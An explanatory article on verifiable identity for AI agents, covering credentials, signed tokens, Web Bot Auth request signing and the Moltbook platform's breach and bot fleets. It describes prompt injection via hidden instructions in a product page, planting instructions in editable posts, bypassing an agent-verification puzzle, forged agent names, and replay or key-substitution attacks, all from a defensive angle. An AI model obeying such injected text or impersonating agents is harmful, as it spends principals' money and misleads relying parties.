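# Verified identity for AI agents and open governance of the platforms that host them

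## What is a verified agent identity?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as browsing, buying or posting, with little supervision. A verified agent identity is a set of statements about an agent that a stranger can check: what software it is, who runs it, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. The idea draws mainly on website certificates and the login systems of large companies, and it is still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidelines on computer security, asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600. In October it published ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency acknowledges that current standards do not yet meet all of them.

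For example, a user called Ana asks the assistant on her phone to find and buy a washing machine for at most £400. The agent searches, writes to several sellers on an online marketplace, bargains with the agents that some of them use, and pays. Ana is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company that runs the assistant's software is the *operator*, and the running copy that serves Ana, with its own history, is an *instance*. The marketplace is an *agent platform*, a service where agents of many owners meet. Moltbook, a social site for agents, is another. The seller is the *relying party*, which has to decide whether to accept the agent's *credential*, a signed digital statement about an agent or its principal that others can check.

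Often the agent has no credential of its own to present. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes people handing their personal and work passwords to agents as already common. The seller then sees a login from Ana's account and may be unable to tell that software is using it. If the agent orders two washing machines, the records will show that Ana ordered both. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the long passwords that one program uses to call another.

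### Authentication, authorisation and audit

*Authentication* is checking who or what is acting, and *authorisation* is checking what the actor may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins. It treats authorisation as the central question for any service, which must decide whether this agent may do this thing, for this party, at this moment. Authentication identifies the parties in that question. When an agent acts for a person, the service must authenticate both the software and the person, and capture what the person meant to delegate.

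An agent can pass both checks and still place a bad order. Suppose instructions hidden in a product page, an attack called *prompt injection*, lead Ana's agent to order a £900 television. The agent is Ana's, and she did ask it to shop, so a seller who checks only those two facts will ship the television. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that authentication and delegation may both be necessary for authorisation, but neither is enough to prove that a specific request falls within the rules. It proposes a cryptographic proof for each request, which would bind together the agent, the request, its context and the policy the request must satisfy.

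Auditors need a reliable record of what an agent did and who authorised it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST paper released for comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions in a form nobody can alter undetected, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it (*non-repudiation*). Such a log is only as reliable as the identities recorded in it. A shared password provides almost none of the information that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists for a useful identity record: the instance, the operator, the authorising human or process, the available tools, the scope of the authority, the period for which it holds, and the evidence needed to reconstruct what the agent did.

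Booth and colleagues' first phase covers agents inside an enterprise, where the enterprise controls both the agent and the systems it touches. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. They left the marketplace seller's problem for later, since every agent the seller deals with comes from outside. The October principles do extend to consumer uses.

### Keys, certificates and tokens

Credentials rest on digital signatures, and a digital signature rests on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who wants it. A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how the pair works. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

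4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key, by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

That is the original message, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the message to "5" on the way, 16 no longer matches it, and making a signature that does requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two primes, and their security depends on how hard that number is to factor. Real signers also sign a short fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself, so the message can be any length.

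A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer was. A *certificate* identifies the key's owner. On the web, a certificate authority checks who controls a website, then signs a certificate that links the site's name to its public key. The browser checks that the signature comes from an authority on its list of accepted ones, then uses the public key to set up a secure connection.

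A *signed token* is a smaller and usually shorter-lived statement of the same type. One example comes from OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may see their calendar. When the user agrees, a server issues a token, often in a format named JSON Web Token. It typically lists the issuer, the user, the service that should receive it, the permissions and an expiry time, and ends with the issuer's signature. The receiving service checks the signature against the issuer's public key and reads the permissions from the token, without asking the issuer each time. Some tokens carry a principal's *delegation*, the grant of limited authority to an agent.

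Most tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. This is a significant weakness for agents. NIST warns that agents carry such tokens and keys across many tools and networks, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Services can already reduce this risk by requiring whoever presents a token to also sign the request with a private key that the issuer has tied to that token, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

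### An ID for each instance

Signatures make a statement checkable, but they don't determine what it should say or what it should be about. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal, in which an ID has two parts. The *identifier* is a unique string of characters that refers to one instance. The *attributes* are any other information relevant to the instance, such as certifications, earlier incidents, or a system card, which is the developer's document on what a system can do and how it performed in tests. For operators who want to start simply, the paper suggests an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance, along with links to the system card, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

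Chan and colleagues attach the ID to an instance rather than to a product such as ChatGPT. An instance is roughly a chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident records.

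The paper describes a few cases where this might help. In one, an agent that makes recommendations across many sites malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. One forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent carries on elsewhere. If every site has the same ID on record, the operator can see that the complaints are all about one agent and shut it down. In another case, a user's agent creates sub-agents with several different companies and has each of them make scam calls. Linked IDs lead investigators from the sub-agents to the agent that created them. According to the paper, the police could probably find that agent anyway by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

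None of this works unless the seller has grounds to rely on the ID it receives. Chan and colleagues give four conditions, all necessary and even together not sufficient:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The stated author is the real author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The relying party trusts the author.

In *tampering*, which breaks condition 1, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the seller. In *ID spoofing*, which breaks condition 2, the attacker makes up an ID and passes it off as a reputable operator's. In *instance spoofing*, which breaks condition 3, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing tools partly address all three. Encrypted connections protect the ID in transit, and the author's signature exposes a forgery. Countering instance spoofing requires binding the ID to the particular messages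 the agent sends, and the paper suggests C2PA, a standard for attaching records of origin to images and other content, as a possible model.

Condition 4 differs from the others because no signature can establish it. Chan and colleagues set it aside, along with the question of whether the attributes are accurate. An operator can sign a link to an outdated document in good faith. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first. Bad faith and laziness are also possible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones, probably because of adverse selection, since a dubious site has more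 use for a seal than a respectable one.

*IDs for AI Systems* recommends only that operators and services run limited experiments where agents can have the most effect, such as making large payments or contacting people by phone. A payment service might limit how many requests it takes from agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues think it should still serve them. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no operator to issue an ID, so strictly requiring one would lock that person out or push them towards a big company. IDs can also expose their users, and people can get around them by lending an ID or passing on what they get with it, much as adults buy alcohol for minors.

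### What the identity refers to

"The agent's identity" can mean several things, and people can easily mistake proof of one for proof of another. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings, and the table shows what each one refers to in Ana's purchase.

| What the identity refers to | In Ana's purchase | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the trained network and its origin | The language model behind the assistant | Model card, fingerprint of the weights | Until retraining |
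| Configured agent: a model with instructions, a persona and tools | The shopping assistant as the operator set it up | Agent card (a public description of what the agent can do), fingerprint of the instructions | A session or task |
| Running process | The program now at work in a data centre | Short-lived certificate | As long as the process runs |
| Delegated authority | Ana's permission to spend up to £400 | OAuth token | As long as the grant |

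A model card discloses information about a model but does not prove that the model now in use is the one it describes. A certificate for a running process is much stronger evidence, but of a narrower claim. SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each program in a data centre a short-lived cryptographic identity, can show that an approved process is connected, but not what it will do next. In the £900 television case, the hidden instructions changed the agent's behaviour while the model, the process certificate and Ana's permission stayed the same. Each credential would still have been genuine and in date. The order would have failed only if the seller had checked it against the £400 limit in Ana's token.

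Delegated authority does not fit neatly into the table, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each carry it. An "instance", as *IDs for AI Systems* uses the term, does not match any row exactly either. Ana's session, for example, is one use of a configured agent, but it may move between several processes on different machines in one afternoon. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues against permanently tying an agent to a network address, a device or a model instance, because any of these can change during a task. It proposes separating the lasting "logical" agent from where it is running.

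### Why passports and fingerprints do not carry over

Identity documents for people rely on physical features, such as fingerprints, faces and irises, that stay with one person for life. A passport is based on the assumption that its holder is a lasting person with rights and duties. A border officer who compares a face with a photograph assumes that, except for twins, only one person has that face.

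Software alone does not tie an identity to a single agent. An operator can run one configured agent as thousands of simultaneous processes, and can rewrite its instructions or swap its model at any time. The closest thing an agent has to a fingerprint is a private key, which is a number stored in a file. Anyone who copies the agent and its key file has two agents that pass the same check, and no one can tell from the key which is the original. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without binding it to particular hardware.

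Reconfiguration is harder to notice, because the credential stays valid while the agent changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this problem for decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identities that do not depend on any single company's login system. These identifiers do not by themselves verify that the holder has legal authority to act, or ensure that an agent is still in the state it was in when the issuer vouched for it. Passport holders also change after their photograph is taken, but usually not as quickly or completely as an agent can.

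Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take this difficulty further in *How to Count AIs*, with a story set in 2030. A household's AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet, and the copies bring in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain one agent's name and build number, but no one will admit responsibility, and some of the helpers no longer exist. It is unclear whether the story involves eighteen assistants or one.

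Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity ties each act to a human principal. *Thick* identity sorts the AI agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one. Thick identity is much harder to establish, because agents copy themselves, work in swarms, and have their parts replaced one by one, and nobody can yet read an agent's goals off its weights. Arbel and colleagues think existing proposals could solve at most the thin problem. A seller who wants to know whom to bill or sue mostly needs thin identity, but even that is not easy to establish, since people who risk liability have a motive to keep their agents hard to trace.

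### Trust and accountability

*Trust* is a justified expectation about conduct. The seller trusts Ana's agent if it has good reason to expect that the agent will pay and keep to the bargain. *Accountability* is the ability to find and sanction someone when conduct goes wrong. Writing on agent identity often conflates the two, but a credential helps far more with accountability than with trust. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes an identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from reliability, which needs its own evidence.

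Identity can still support trust indirectly. If an agent keeps the same identifier, a record of its conduct can build up, and a cheat cannot escape a bad reputation by starting again. The prospect of a remedy if something goes wrong also helps. Chan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate, and observe that passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when the ride-hailing company has verified the driver. As an example of what happens without such a link, they cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and setting up multiple fake accounts to stream it. This is called a *Sybil attack*, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape limits.

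But accountability requires more than finding someone. The principal may live in another country or have no money, as Arbel and colleagues stress, and may have had no practical way to foresee what the agent would do. A verified name is less useful to the seller if the seller can't act on it.

Two proposals aim to make dealings with agents more reliable. The first, verified identity, would give agents credentials that others can check and tie them to their principals and operators. Schemes called "know your agent" would also vet the parties behind the agents, roughly as banks vet customers. The second, open governance, would have the platforms where agents meet publish their rules, decisions, ownership and incidents so that outsiders could check them. A seller on the marketplace depends on how the platform ranks agents, whom it removes and whether it admits to break-ins, and a valid credential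 from Ana's agent doesn't show any of that. The test for both proposals is whether they give a relying party better grounds for its expectations, or only a name to pursue afterwards. A platform could adopt either one alone, for example by verifying every agent while keeping its own affairs secret, or by publishing everything without knowing who its members are.

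## What happened on an agent platform that verified no one?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened at the end of January 2026 with neither verified identity for agents nor open governance. Agents post, comment and vote, while people, in principle, only watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all of its code. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run on a schedule and act through other software. Within days the agents seemed to be founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and calling for the end of humanity. Screenshots of their posts spread widely, and the site soon reported 1.5 million agents.

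### Signing up

The software developer Simon Willison captured the launch screen, which told owners to send the site's instructions to their agent, wait for a claim link and then tweet to verify ownership. A copy of the instruction file, OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook*, gives the details:

1. The owner tells the agent to read a file on Moltbook's website.
2. The agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description of itself.
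3. Moltbook returns an API key, a claim link and a verification code.
4. The agent saves the key and passes the link to its owner.
5. The owner posts the code on X, formerly Twitter, and Moltbook activates the account.

The post on X proved that whoever controlled the account had also received the code. That is a reasonable check of ownership, much like the emailed link that confirms an address. But it identified only an X handle, which doesn't have to carry a real name, and one person can have several handles.

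It was no evidence that an AI held the key, because the request in step 2 is an ordinary web request that a person can send by hand or with a short script. The API key was also a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has it, so Moltbook couldn't tell whether a later post came from the agent, its owner, or someone who had stolen the key.

### What Wiz found

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes had access to its entire production database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a database key. The key would have been harmless if the database had restricted who could read or change which records, but it did not. The researchers could read about 1.5 million API keys belonging to agents, 35,000 email addresses (at least one press report gives a much lower figure) and 4,060 private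 conversations between agents. In some of these conversations, agents had shared keys to outside services such as OpenAI's.

Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, and this was true even of the best-known agents. Wiz could also change existing posts, and confirmed this by editing one. The ability to edit posts was arguably more dangerous than the leak, because thousands of agents read them and an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. Moltbook's team fixed the security holes in several rounds, finishing about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the site's agents.

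The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for roughly every 88 agents. The platform did not limit registrations, so a simple loop could create millions of accounts. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* in the Russian magazine Afisha Daily. If so, his test alone could account for a third of the site's agents.

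Wiz concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots. But the figure of 88 agents per owner may mislead, because it is just the total number of agents divided by the total number of owners. According to an unofficial copy of Moltbook's original terms, each X account could claim one agent. If the site enforced that rule, most of the 1.5 million accounts had no confirmed owner, and the typical owner had one agent.

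### Who wrote the posts?

Nagli told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Some of the most famous posts probably came from people. In one, an agent seemed to urge other agents to invent a secret language that humans couldn't read. People had staged it by exploiting the site's weak security, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

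Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents check the site on a regular cycle, so an agent should post at fairly even intervals without human intervention and at less even ones when a person steps in. Li's measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

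Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The other 82% of accounts posted too little to be classified.

Evenly spaced posts are evidence of a scheduler, however, and a fixed script that never calls a language model would also count as autonomous. Li did not know the true status of any account, so the main check was a natural experiment. After the breach, Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours and reset every key. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, since scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and renew the keys. But the paper also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and it contradicts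 the earlier explanation by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the human operators.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes and found that none was clearly autonomous, but could not classify two of them. Of the other four, three were irregular and one was in the unclear range. Moltbook's own instruction file probably contributed a lot to one of the themes, agents' talk of "my human", by suggesting that agents share something they had helped their human with.

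*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), which covers almost the same two weeks, finds close to the opposite: it estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15 to 20% of active posters. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) followed 175,036 agents over 61 days and offers no estimate, because Moltbook did not verify whether accounts were what they claimed to be. That seems the safest position, given how much the other two papers' results differ.

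An agent that posts on schedule without supervision may still be repeating its owner's ideas. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, a study of why some Moltbook agents stay original. All 11 had configured their agents personally and supplied guidance or source material. Owners whose agents wrote more varied posts tended to change that material when the output became repetitive.

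### Why authorship is harder to prove than ownership

A platform can test who controls an agent, and so who owns it, by asking for something only the owner can do, such as posting a code from a particular X account. It can't test authorship this way, because authorship depends on how the text was produced and the platform receives only the finished text.

Moltbook receives the same kind of message, sent with the same key, however a post originates. If a post announces that machines should replace people, the agent's owner may have written it and told the agent to post it word for word. The owner may instead have asked for "something shocking about humans", or written a rebellious personality into the agent's settings a week earlier. Or the agent may have picked the subject after reading other posts. It isn't obvious at what point the post stops being the owner's and becomes the agent's.

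In February Moltbook introduced a *reverse CAPTCHA*, a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve within the time limit much more easily than a person can. But a person can set up a program that has an AI solve the puzzle and then publishes whatever the person wants, as the Brazilian business magazine Exame points out in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). *When Agents Talk* reports that people did get past the site's agent verification and ran high-volume spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

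*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a more careful version of such a test. The website keeps a private library of story templates. For each test, it fills one with random names and values, works out the answer to a question from those values, and sends the visitor only the story and the question. A language model can read the story and answer, but a simple script should struggle. Eight models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process, not credentials).

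Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by how they browse. They recorded 720 visits by twelve people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent, and trained four classifiers on the data. On shopping tasks that were not in their training data, the classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. The study covered only three kinds of agent, so the result is weak evidence about agents built differently.

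Both methods test for a language model's *participation*, which Xu and Li define as the use of model output to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. An owner who dictates a post and leaves the puzzle to the model meets that definition, and a login can't rule out dictation either. The puzzle is still useful against spam because every attempt uses some of the spammer's computing power. It also guards against a plain script using a verified agent's credentials, which a login can't do.

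### The sale to Meta

On 10 March 2026 Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The price is not public. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research unit. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), Meta praised their approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory", which suggests that it was more interested in how agents find each other than in what they post.

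New terms of service followed within days. Under the old terms, AI agents were responsible for the content they posted, and owners were responsible for monitoring them. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* reports that the new terms make owners "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do. This applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. Owners must be at least 13 or have a parent's consent.

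The owner is now liable for a post no matter who wrote it, which is sensible because nobody can establish who did. But this only helps if someone can find the owner, and sign-up still ran through X.

By 1 October, when Exame took a sample of the site's posts and comments, owners also had to confirm an email address. The site reported 2.92 million registered agents, with 214,000 (7.3%) verified and linked to a human. Discussion had shifted from consciousness to engineering and security. The ten most active accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, while the top ten in the viral phase had written 6%. Three of the accounts Exame examined posted about every three minutes, although the site's public limit is one post every 30 minutes.

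### Which remedy fits which failure?

Ordinary security would have prevented the most serious failures. Access rules on the database would have protected the keys, email addresses and private messages and kept strangers from editing posts. A cap on registrations would have slowed the scripts. An identity scheme does not replace these measures. If the same team had run one on the same database, it could have made the breach worse, because exposing a file that links every agent to a person's verified identity does more damage than exposing a list of email addresses.

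A better credential design could have limited the damage. If each agent had signed its posts with its own private key, the database would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate an agent. Readers could also have detected altered posts if they got the public keys from somewhere the intruder couldn't change.

Agent identity would have helped most with the fleets of accounts. In Li's data, four accounts wrote about 32% of the collected comments, nearly all on a single day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. Li attributes them to one controller, but concedes that their comments were varied enough to suggest several operators. If Moltbook had verified owners, it could have checked and limited how many accounts each person ran. An X account is too weak for this, because the site would need evidence that its owners are distinct people,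 which personhood credentials are meant to supply.

The staged posts are harder to prevent. Better security would have stopped outsiders from posting through other people's agents, but an owner with one fully verified agent could still have dictated a manifesto to it. With verification, reporters could at least have identified the owner and asked about the post.

Other failures arose because Moltbook had not published facts about the platform. In February, journalists repeated the site's count of 1.5 million agents, and the number of owners came out only because Wiz got into the database. Registrations are also a poor guide to activity. By mid-June, Lai and colleagues had found posts or comments from just 181,585 agents. Moltbook could have published all three numbers without verifying anyone. It could also have reported which posts and votes changed while the database was open, which outsiders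 cannot reconstruct. Exame could not establish whether the accounts that post every three minutes have permission to exceed the limit or whether Moltbook has stopped enforcing it, and knowing who owns them would not answer that.

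## How can an agent prove which company and software run it?

Every program that requests a web page, including an ordinary browser, sends a line of text naming itself, called the *User-Agent* header. The sender writes this line, and nothing on the web checks it. OpenAI's service for fetching pages on behalf of ChatGPT users includes "ChatGPT-User/1.0" in its header, and anyone can write a script that sends the same text to a marketplace and poses as ChatGPT.

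Some genuine agents also identify themselves as another program. An agent that works through Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome from, may have to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*). Amazon complains that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*).

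Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes a harder case, using data from the security company Cequence. In September, a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day a telephone company's websites began receiving a new stream of visits. The visitors looked like people at desktop computers. They signed in, passed the second login check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts, and within three weeks they were making at least 19,000 requests a day. A browser update exposed them because 98% of this traffic moved to the new version within about 48 hours, as if a single operator had updated all of its browsers at once, while the company's customers took about two weeks.

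The older alternative is to check where a request comes from. Operators such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the network (IP) addresses their services use, so a site can check whether a visitor claiming to be ChatGPT connects from one of OpenAI's addresses. This catches crude impostors. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports that in one day, address checks exposed about 6.3 million requests that falsely claimed to come from AI bots while searching for passwords and other private files. About 1,600 addresses, nearly all at one cloud provider, sent 94% of these requests, and most of those addresses rotated through the same dozen bot names.

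But many agents run on rented cloud machines, and the cloud company may give the same address to another customer next week. In a sample of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Address lists also don't help with agents that run on the user's own computer. Anthropic publishes lists for its servers, but sites cannot verify requests that Claude Code, its coding agent, sends from users' devices, according to Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026).

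### How often do sites accept a forged name?

The most quoted measurement of how many websites accept forged agent names comes from DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots. DataDome sent requests under a forged ChatGPT name to 698,214 sites and concluded that 80% of websites had no protection against this. According to another DataDome report, most of the sites returned "200 OK", the web's standard code for a successful request, and DataDome counted that as full access.

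An online shop that wants customers returns the same status code to almost anyone who requests its home page. So the test shows that most sites will serve a page to a visitor with a forged name, but not that the forged name helped the visitor get it. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* repeats the figure and overstates it by calling it a "free pass" for forged identities.

A later test by DataDome is somewhat more useful because it looked at whether sites reacted. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026), 65.3% of the popular websites tested detected none of ten simulated bots, and only 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten. The test covered bots in general, though, and a forged agent name is only one of the tricks they use.

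Forged requests appear to be numerous but a small share of all requests made in AI agents' names. In February 2026 DataDome saw 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's main crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's. Perplexity's crawler was impersonated at the highest rate, in just under 2.4% of requests made in its name. DataDome can only count the forgeries it catches, but if these figures are roughly right, a site that believed every AI agent's name would usually be correct.

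A single site can face far more impersonation than the average. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, and Help Net Security reports that all of them went to the sign-in page to try stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times as many as the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

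### Signing each request

*Web Bot Auth* adds a signature that a site can check. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests also known as RFC 9421, to automated traffic. It works as follows:

1. The operator makes a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text. The text contains chosen parts of the request, the operator's web address, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
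3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the operator's address.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
5. The site rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

Suppose Ana's agent, whose operator has the website assistant.example, orders a washing machine from market.example. With the long values shortened and the "https" prefix left out, the request might look like this:

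```
POST /orders
Host: market.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400; expires=1796126460;
    keyid="k7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rm9x...:

item=417&quantity=1
```

The times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for one minute from noon UTC on 1 December 2026. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key and identifies which key in the operator's file the site should use. "@authority" stands for the name of the site the request is addressed to. If an attacker changes the expiry time or substitutes another operator's address, the text that market.example rebuilds no longer matches the signature, and the check fails.

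However, the signed text does not include the washing machine. Meunier and Major require the signature to cover the site's name or the full address of the page, and let the operator decide what else to sign. An attacker who copies the three headers from this request could attach them to a different order for the rest of the minute. The agent can prevent this by also signing the method (here POST, which submits data), the path (/orders) and a fingerprint of the request's body, which contains the item and quantity. The table shows which attacks would pass the signature check before the signature expires.

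| What the attacker does with the copied signature | Only the site's name signed | Method and path also signed | Fingerprint of the body also signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it to another site | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Uses it to request a different page | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Sends the order again with "quantity=2" | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sends exactly the same order again | Passes | Passes | Passes |

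The last row is a *replay*. To stop it, the agent can include a *nonce*, a random value used only once, and the site can reject any nonce it has seen before. Web Bot Auth does not require this, because a large site would have to share a record of recent nonces across all its servers. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and checks these signatures for them, keeps no such record and instead recommends an expiry time of about a minute. Meunier and Major themselves recommend a limit of 24 hours, which leaves much more time for a replay.

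An attacker still has to get hold of a signature to copy. Encryption hides the headers from eavesdroppers, but an intermediary that handles the site's traffic can read them, and they may end up in logs. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told the IETF, which develops many internet technical standards, that he and a colleague feared RFC 9421 signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would be useless on any other connection.

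The marketplace can also credit an order to the wrong operator if it looks up keys by fingerprint alone. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at evil.example and signs a request that correctly gives that address, so the marketplace saves the key. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but gives assistant.example as the address. The marketplace finds the saved key, confirms the signature and credits the order to Ana's operator. The operator could not detect this, because the marketplace never contacted its website. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

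Theft of the operator's private key is worse, because the thief can sign anything. Web Bot Auth gives the operator no way to tell sites that a key is no longer valid. The operator can only delete the key from the published file, and each site keeps accepting it until the site's saved copy of the file expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example.

### What the signature identifies

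A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show that the operator is honest, and a fraudster can register a new address whenever the old one gets a bad reputation. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A seller can keep a record of how agents from assistant.example behave and be fairly sure that it includes only their behaviour.

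The address may also belong to a supplier rather than the operator. For example, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service provides cloud browsers for other companies' agents. It signs their traffic with its own key, and Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for each customer, according to Rijo. Until then, a site can tell that a request came through Amazon's service but not which customer sent it. Meunier and Major's protocol lets an agent and a remote browser both sign the same request. The browser's signature then shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised this.

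### Adoption at the end of 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The IETF approved a working group for it that October and adopted the protocol as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. The protocol is not yet a standard, and the current draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Companies are already using the protocol, although its text is not final. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and several firms that handle traffic between websites and their visitors check signatures. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a typical arrangement, in which Akamai verifies the signature before the request reaches the site, and the site chooses whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the visitor. Visa's scheme for agent payments builds on the same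 protocol.

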